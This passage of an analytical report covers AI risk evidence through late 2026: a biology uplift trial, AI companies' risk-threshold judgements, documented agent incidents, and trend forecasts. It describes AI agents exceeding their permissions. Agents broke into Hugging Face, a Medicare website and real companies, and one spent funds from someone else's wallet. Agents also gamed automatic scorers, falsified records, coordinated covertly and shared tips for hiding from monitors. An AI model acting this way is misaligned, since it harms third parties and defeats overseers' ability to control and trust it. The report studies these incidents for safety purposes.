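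The participants worked alone on five tasks that represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless. They received no protocols or teaching apart from safety training and a short course on using AI. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

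Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. AI helped so little partly because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Refusals don't explain the result, because the companies' safety filters were off. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text.

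Some smaller results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

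So few people completed the three tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, they calculated that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the tasks. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

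It is even weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. Some obstacles came from the models' mistakes, and newer models may make fewer of them. Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology model that already analyses genetic sequences more reliably. Other obstacles came from the participants' lack of practical skill, since nobody can keep cells alive without learning to work cleanly. Better text won't quickly fix that, although clearer visual guidance or automated laboratory equipment might. How dangerous newer models are to the public depends a great deal on which kind of obstacle matters more.

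AI might help a trained biologist more than it helped the trial's participants, because a biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. SFist (2026) described scientists alarmed by what chatbots had told them about biological weapons, but experts still thought an attack would take considerable skill. The trial was easier than making a weapon in that participants had a laboratory and materials and did the tasks separately, but harder in that they could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions.

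For AI to create a serious biological danger, it would have to get people past the step that currently stops them, and at least one of them would have to want to cause an epidemic. That person would also need a dangerous virus, the materials to make it and a way to spread it. Such an attack has more requirements than hacking, but one success could kill so many people that even a modest uplift would matter. The 1.4 estimate is therefore not reassuring, despite its uncertainty.

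### What Anthropic concluded about newer models

Companies have tested more recent models for biological risk, and their judgements are more worrying than the trial's results. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card (a safety document) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

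A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold without showing that it has, because it can't rule the danger out. That can be sensible, since proof might require someone to make a weapon. OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking when it first said that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 would be a present danger only if its help could make up for a user's lack of practical skill and the user could get past Anthropic's safeguards.

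Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. AISI's experience with hacking supports his doubt. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but the Astra models beat it on their first attempt. A biology test that today's models fail could become outdated just as quickly.

### Why hacking and biology differ

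A hacking test can be much closer to the real crime than a biology test can. GPT-6.2 Astra carries out every step of an attack on a simulated network itself, from finding a weakness to taking control, and attacking a real network would require most of the same work. The remaining doubts are about who can use such a model and whether defenders would stop it. The NCSC has reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, although Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, noted that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

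In biology, most of the work remains after a chatbot has given its answer. The best trial of whether chatbots help with that work used models that are now more than a year old, and found little or no benefit. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5.5 suggests that the danger has grown since then, but it does not show how much better a person would do in a laboratory with the model's help.

So current models can carry out a serious cyberattack, but their ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon is still unproven. That is a reason for different policies on the two risks. A government can use existing tests to justify requiring hospitals and banks to strengthen their networks now, but anyone who wants to restrict a model because of biological risk has to rely partly on expert judgement or a forecast. The laboratory work in Hong's trial took only eight weeks, and a similar trial with current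 models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect could greatly reduce the uncertainty about biological risk.

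## What real incidents and misuse show

AISI's hardest cyber range had no security team and no real victim, so it could not show what happens when AI agents attack a working company. OpenAI's agents had already attacked one in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

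The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each task requires breaking in through one particular weakness. Many of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, with its hacking safeguards turned off.

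OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Nearly all the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something.

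About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway.

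The count of four affected accounts understates the intrusion. OpenAI found that its agents had run commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live dataset service, gained administrator-level access to a group of its computers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and put part of it in public repositories. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never took effect. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

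OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked the internal server offline, and investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

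The attack faded from 12 July, partly because many of the test runs ended and partly because the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. Hugging Face also cut off the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). When it announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after another group of them had set off an alarm by attacking its own systems.

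Hugging Face, the victim, responded before the company that had lost control of its agents. But Hugging Face's defences had a weakness too. The worst of the intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face later changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on "any day of the week".

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack. In early experiments, its standard product setup made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. That is reassuring for customers, but companies turn safeguards off in these tests to measure what a model can do, and they will need to keep running such tests.

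OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events, but its own findings make that hard to accept in full. During training, it had sometimes rewarded agents for answers they got by cheating, and in runs that contributed to the research model, agents had become more likely to probe systems they weren't supposed to touch. Even if impossible tasks can be avoided, agents can carry habits learned in training into other settings.

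Under the scope agreed with OpenAI, the independent investigation did not cover the extent of the break-in, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out. About 7% of the agents' records contained entries the agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small trials of a way to deceive the automatic scorer, and they saw no sign of an attempt to deceive people.

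### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The agent took public and non-public data from the Medicare site and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

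Nobody stopped this agent or noticed it at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
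| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 92 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). OpenAI did wait four weeks after recording the breach, then reported it to an address meant for the public. The government took nine more days to tell its own leaders, so a law that only required companies to report sooner would not have prevented the whole delay.

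The data were apparently not very sensitive, but the breach is worrying in a way that the Hugging Face attack is not, because the agent was doing ordinary research. Someone testing a model's hacking ability should expect it to try to hack, but a health researcher who asks an agent for spending figures would not expect a breach.

### The cases companies have published

OpenAI set up a voluntary system for reporting such behaviour on 16 September and had published 19 cases by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most were from May or June and that the company had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one that OpenAI classed as critical, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent came across somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet. It questioned whether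 it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and spent money from the wallet to finish a task.

The first six reports also described models that hid mistakes or made up data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such runs. These changes should prevent many repeats, but not every kind of misbehaviour. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

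Anthropic's three break-ins had a different cause. Because of a misunderstanding between the company and its outside testing partner, Claude could reach the internet, although Anthropic's instructions told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither company knew about the mistake at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models responded as they came across signs that their targets were real:

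- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry that programmers use. It correctly reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real, then talked itself out of believing that it was. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used. The registry's security systems removed the software after about an hour.
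- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company was real, it stopped by itself.

Anthropic found these cases by checking 141,006 test runs in July, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic considers this mostly an operational failure and draws "cautious optimism" from the newest model's decision to stop. It is largely right about the operational failure, since Claude had been given false information about where it was. But the optimism is based on a single run, and the model had already broken in before it stopped. Anthropic concedes that it did not compare the models under controlled conditions. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents as well, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the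 period when they happened.

### People who used AI to attack

In all these cases the agents were trying to finish a task, and nobody had asked them to harm the victims. In other cases, people have deliberately used AI to carry out attacks.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said a small number of the attempts had succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, and told the victims and the authorities.

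Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. People still chose the targets. The percentage measures labour saved, not damage, but if staff time limited the group and people now do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude's reports sometimes included credentials that didn't work or supposed secrets that were already public, and someone had to check them.

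These figures are Anthropic's own. Security researchers criticised it for not publishing the technical traces that would have let them check its account.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The harm to these victims was real, but far less severe than the catastrophes that the emergency bills are meant to prevent.

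The attackers in both campaigns used a public product with its safeguards on. OpenAI and Anthropic may be right that those safeguards would have prevented the accidents in their tests, but the safeguards did not keep out determined attackers. Closing the accounts did stop these attackers from using Claude.

### Does little damage mean that defences work?

People who oppose emergency action can point to defences that worked. The first Australian agency kept its non-public data from OpenAI's agent, the software registry removed Claude's malicious upload, and Hugging Face dealt with the break-in without knowing where it came from. The companies then changed how they run tests. Industries usually become safer this way, by finding faults while the damage is still small.

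Others see the same events as warnings, and the history of nuclear power shows why. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with the reactor near full power, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission's report on the accident described the earlier incident and the unheeded memo.

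The Davis-Besse plant avoided serious damage largely because it was running at low power, which would not protect the next plant. So for each AI case, it matters what kept the damage small and whether that would also have worked against an attacker who wanted to do harm.

| Event | What ended it or limited the damage | Would it have stopped someone who meant harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Test runs ended, the agents found little of use, and Hugging Face cut off access | Only Hugging Face's response |
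| Medicare website | The agent wanted only statistics | No |
| Claude's malicious upload | The registry removed it after about an hour | Partly, since 15 systems had already run it |
| Claude's third break-in | The model decided to stop | No |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic closed the accounts | Yes, but after some break-ins had succeeded |

Defences helped limit the damage, but the agents' modest aims helped at least as much. The Medicare case is the closest to Davis-Besse, because nothing anyone did limited the damage. The Hugging Face case is better evidence for the optimists, though the defences there only had to work against agents pursuing a test score.

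The comparisons with nuclear power and the atomic bomb share a limit, because nobody has a theory for calculating what 700 agents would do with a more destructive goal. The cyber range results suggest that the agents would be able to carry out such a goal, but not that they would acquire it. Amodei's forecast of a possible takeover of the internet within 6–12 months depends on both the ability and the goal.

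Developers and victims often fail to notice when agents break in. OpenAI took months to discover three of the four cases it published in October, and the victims in Anthropic's cases had to be told. This weakens any policy that relies on stopping an attack after it starts, including an emergency shutdown order. An official can't order a company to stop an agent that nobody knows is attacking, so these policies need better monitoring first.

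METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the worst cases, The Decoder reported in July. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. AI companies face a harder choice, because publishing an incident may give evidence to people who will sue or investigate them.

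### What is missing from the record

Companies have decided which cases to publish, and outsiders have found some that they left out. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had discovered more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki. Over about two months, the agents had used the wiki to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a way for the others to carry on. In a second article two days later, Fortune reported that agents had reached other websites too. OpenAI had acknowledged other targets but had published details only about Hugging Face.

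OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that the company would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026). People outside OpenAI cannot yet verify this.

The published cases also can't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, but dividing the 19 cases by that total would give a meaningless rate, because the company chose the cases and a single one can involve hundreds of agents. The cluster of cases in May and June doesn't prove that behaviour has improved since. It could reflect one badly trained model or the period that OpenAI searched most thoroughly.

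METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers several companies and lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone or tried to avoid detection. METR collected known cases, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often agents deceive people in general.

Anthropic provides the closest thing to an incident rate. Six of its 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But those runs were hacking exercises with safeguards off, and a break-in could happen only where the test had been set up wrongly. A hospital can't use the figure to estimate how likely its own AI agent is to misbehave, or to judge whether the risk is rising. That would require a count of the tasks agents carry out in ordinary use and a common definition of an incident, and no company has published both.

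The record of misuse can also miss attacks that people carry out with open-weight models on their own computers. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude on its own systems, and it discloses campaigns it has detected, but it cannot see those attacks. If criminals move to open-weight models as those models improve, the number of published cases could fall while the number of attacks rises.

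## How far ahead the trend can be read

Nobody counts AI incidents consistently enough to plot them over time, so forecasters measure what models can do and extend those measurements into the future. The best-known curves track how well a model predicts text and how long a task it can complete, but they don't measure harm.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more computing power, more data or a larger model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI, found that the loss was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%. A company can use such a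 formula to estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

The formula predicts a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it ordinary, so knowing how to find a flaw in a bank's software would barely change it. In June, Amodei described scaling laws more loosely, as relating computing power to general cognitive ability. That adds the claim that a model with a lower loss is more capable in general. This claim has held up well so far, but it doesn't predict when any particular ability will appear.

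Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks. At 95% per step it will complete 36%, and at 99% it will complete 82%. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would see almost none at first and then a sharp increase.

### How METR measures a time horizon

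Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, avoided this problem by testing models on whole tasks. They introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. They calculated it in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is to pick out a certain type of file from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes eight hours.
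2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time.
3. They ran each model about eight times on each task, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

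The horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unsupervised. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work, and the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the simple explanation that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of the task. That would make the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. On that model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 17 hours could do only tasks of about 15 minutes with 99% success. A hospital would find such unreliability on longer tasks unacceptable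 in a system for prescribing drugs, but a criminal attacking many companies might tolerate it.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and found faster growth. On the new tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the old tasks, it was 165 days for models released since 2023, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. Both sets still show that recent growth is faster than the long-run average.

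By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had raised the longest measured time horizon to about 17 hours, and the test was running out of hard tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder noted that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

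Outsiders who reanalysed METR's data found the growth rate more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the differences between people, could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

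In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means equal distances on the chart don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. Outside the range from two to 30 minutes, they found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

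### Extending the curve by a year

If a model starts with a horizon of 17 hours in April 2026, the future depends heavily on which doubling time continues:

| Doubling time | Horizon in April 2027 | Horizon in April 2028 | Reaches one working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months (the long-run rate) | 56 hours | 183 hours | Early 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 117 hours | 810 hours | Mid-2027 |
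| 89 days (since 2024) | 290 hours | 5,000 hours | Early 2027 |

We can test this method by applying it a year earlier. METR's revised horizon for o3, released in April 2025, is about two hours. Doubling every seven months from there would have given less than seven hours for April 2026. Doubling every 143 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues estimated from models released in 2024, would have given about 12. The actual figure was about 17, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 2.6 at the long-run rate and 1.4 at the recent rate. Both forecasts underestimated progress, but they were respectable for a technology that changed so much in a year.

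A 117-hour horizon would mean quite a lot for hacking, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity and resemble an attacker's work. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, which would take human experts about 20 hours, offers a rough check. METR's curve predicts that a model with a 17-hour horizon would succeed slightly less than half the time, and the two versions of Mythos Preview together succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. One network is a small sample, but the prediction was about right.

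A model with a 117-hour horizon might carry out attacks that would take a skilled person about three working weeks. An attacker could try again after a failure, though retries would help less than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

The figure is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, because METR's tasks involve no laboratory work. It provides no evidence about whether a model would attack anyone without being told to, and Amodei's warning about the next 6–12 months also depends on that. Nor does it account for safeguards, defenders, or how many people have both access to the model and a reason to misuse it.

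### How much AI speeds up AI research

All three rows of the table assume a constant doubling time. Recursive self-improvement could shorten it, so forecasters look for signs that AI is already speeding up AI development.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share Claude led doesn't directly measure how much faster research became. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by about 35%. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time checking its work.

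Staff estimates are higher. gentic.news reported that in March 2026 the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output. Such estimates may be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

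Even a correct estimate of code output can mislead about research progress. If a researcher spends half their time writing code, a tool that writes it instantly can at most double the speed of their research. Kwa has argued that a large rise in Anthropic's code output implies a smaller rise in research progress, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

METR therefore tried to measure progress directly. Anthropic gave it access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of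 the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

This is the best evidence so far that recursive self-improvement has begun, because METR is independent and saw data that outsiders can't. But readers have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

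Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump, in which Mythos was a sudden improvement and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks Anthropic's newer internal models rule this out. A single jump would bring every later date forward once, by some months, while an acceleration caused by AI could lead to further acceleration, as Christiano fears.

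Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the second possibility furthest. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires capabilities to advance at twice their fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already met it. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because researchers have observed the acceleration for about a year, at one company, and know its size only to within a factor of about two.

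### New dates for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group also publishes regular forecasts, and it revised them sharply in response to METR's assessment.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was published five days after the assessment. All its forecasters said that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

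They used several methods:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to study | July to September 2027 |
| Extend workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each gain on a general index of AI capability | July to December 2027 |
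| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker than it looks because they share evidence. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report influenced them more than anything else, and the rest of the table relies heavily on what AI companies and their staff report about themselves. If METR's true figure were 1.3 rather than 2, the February 2027 date would have no basis, and some of the others would probably move later too. When the forecasters also required their model to match a modest acceleration in May 2026, its dates became later.

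### How earlier forecasts fared

These forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. *AI 2027* presented a scenario, not quite a best guess, in which AI took over all coding by early 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo gave even odds at the time of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, sooner than his colleagues expected. Three months later they all expected it in 2027.

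A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because any predictable change belongs in the current forecast. Three moves in the same direction during 2026 might mean the group reacts too slowly to new evidence, in which case its dates could still be too late. But three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence.

The forecasts that we can already check have missed on both sides:

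| Forecast | What happened | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, on progress during 2025 | Measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% | Expected too much |
| Ryan Greenblatt, on a possible eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 | GPT-5's horizon was between two and four hours, depending on the set of tasks | Expected too much |
| Ajeya Cotra, in January 2026, on a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year | The frontier reached about 12 hours in February and 17 in April | Expected too little |
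| Kokotajlo's model, in August 2026, on AI making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November (less than a 4% chance) | METR's assessment implied about 1.7 times | Expected too little, if METR is right |

Each of these forecasters reported the miss publicly. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that much larger training runs had not produced the jump he had thought possible. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast "much too conservative" seven weeks after she made it, although METR's estimate for the model that changed her mind ranged from five to 66 hours.

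Forecasts predicted too much progress for 2025 and too little for 2026, as one would expect if growth sped up between the two years. This record doesn't support the claim that people who extend trends always overestimate AI progress, or that they always underestimate it.

Longer forecasts have hardly any track record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. But too few of the predicted dates have passed to show which method works. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before, so the estimate was not very firm.

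### Benchmarks and real work

A program can mark METR's original tasks automatically, but no such program exists for most work. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, so models may have improved most at the tasks that are easiest to measure.

In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues scored many of their tasks for "messiness", for example whether the situation changed while the model was working. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on less messy ones. This suggests that models' ability to do messy work lags but is still growing.

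METR examined the problem again in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

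This is a serious objection to the most dramatic forecasts, because designing a good test is a normal part of AI research, and an AI that can't do it won't replace the best human researchers. Anthropic has some evidence against this objection. According to gentic.news, the company compared human and model choices of the next step in research sessions, and the best model's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% five months earlier. But picking the next step in a project someone else began is a narrower skill than deciding what to study.

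The gap looks even larger inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google figures on the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Some of this difference may come from which people are timed. METR times professionals who are new to the project, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors new to METR's own software took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in it than its maintainers did. If OpenAI and Google measure tasks by how long their experienced staff would need, that alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are also extrapolations, since METR's old test could not measure such capable models.

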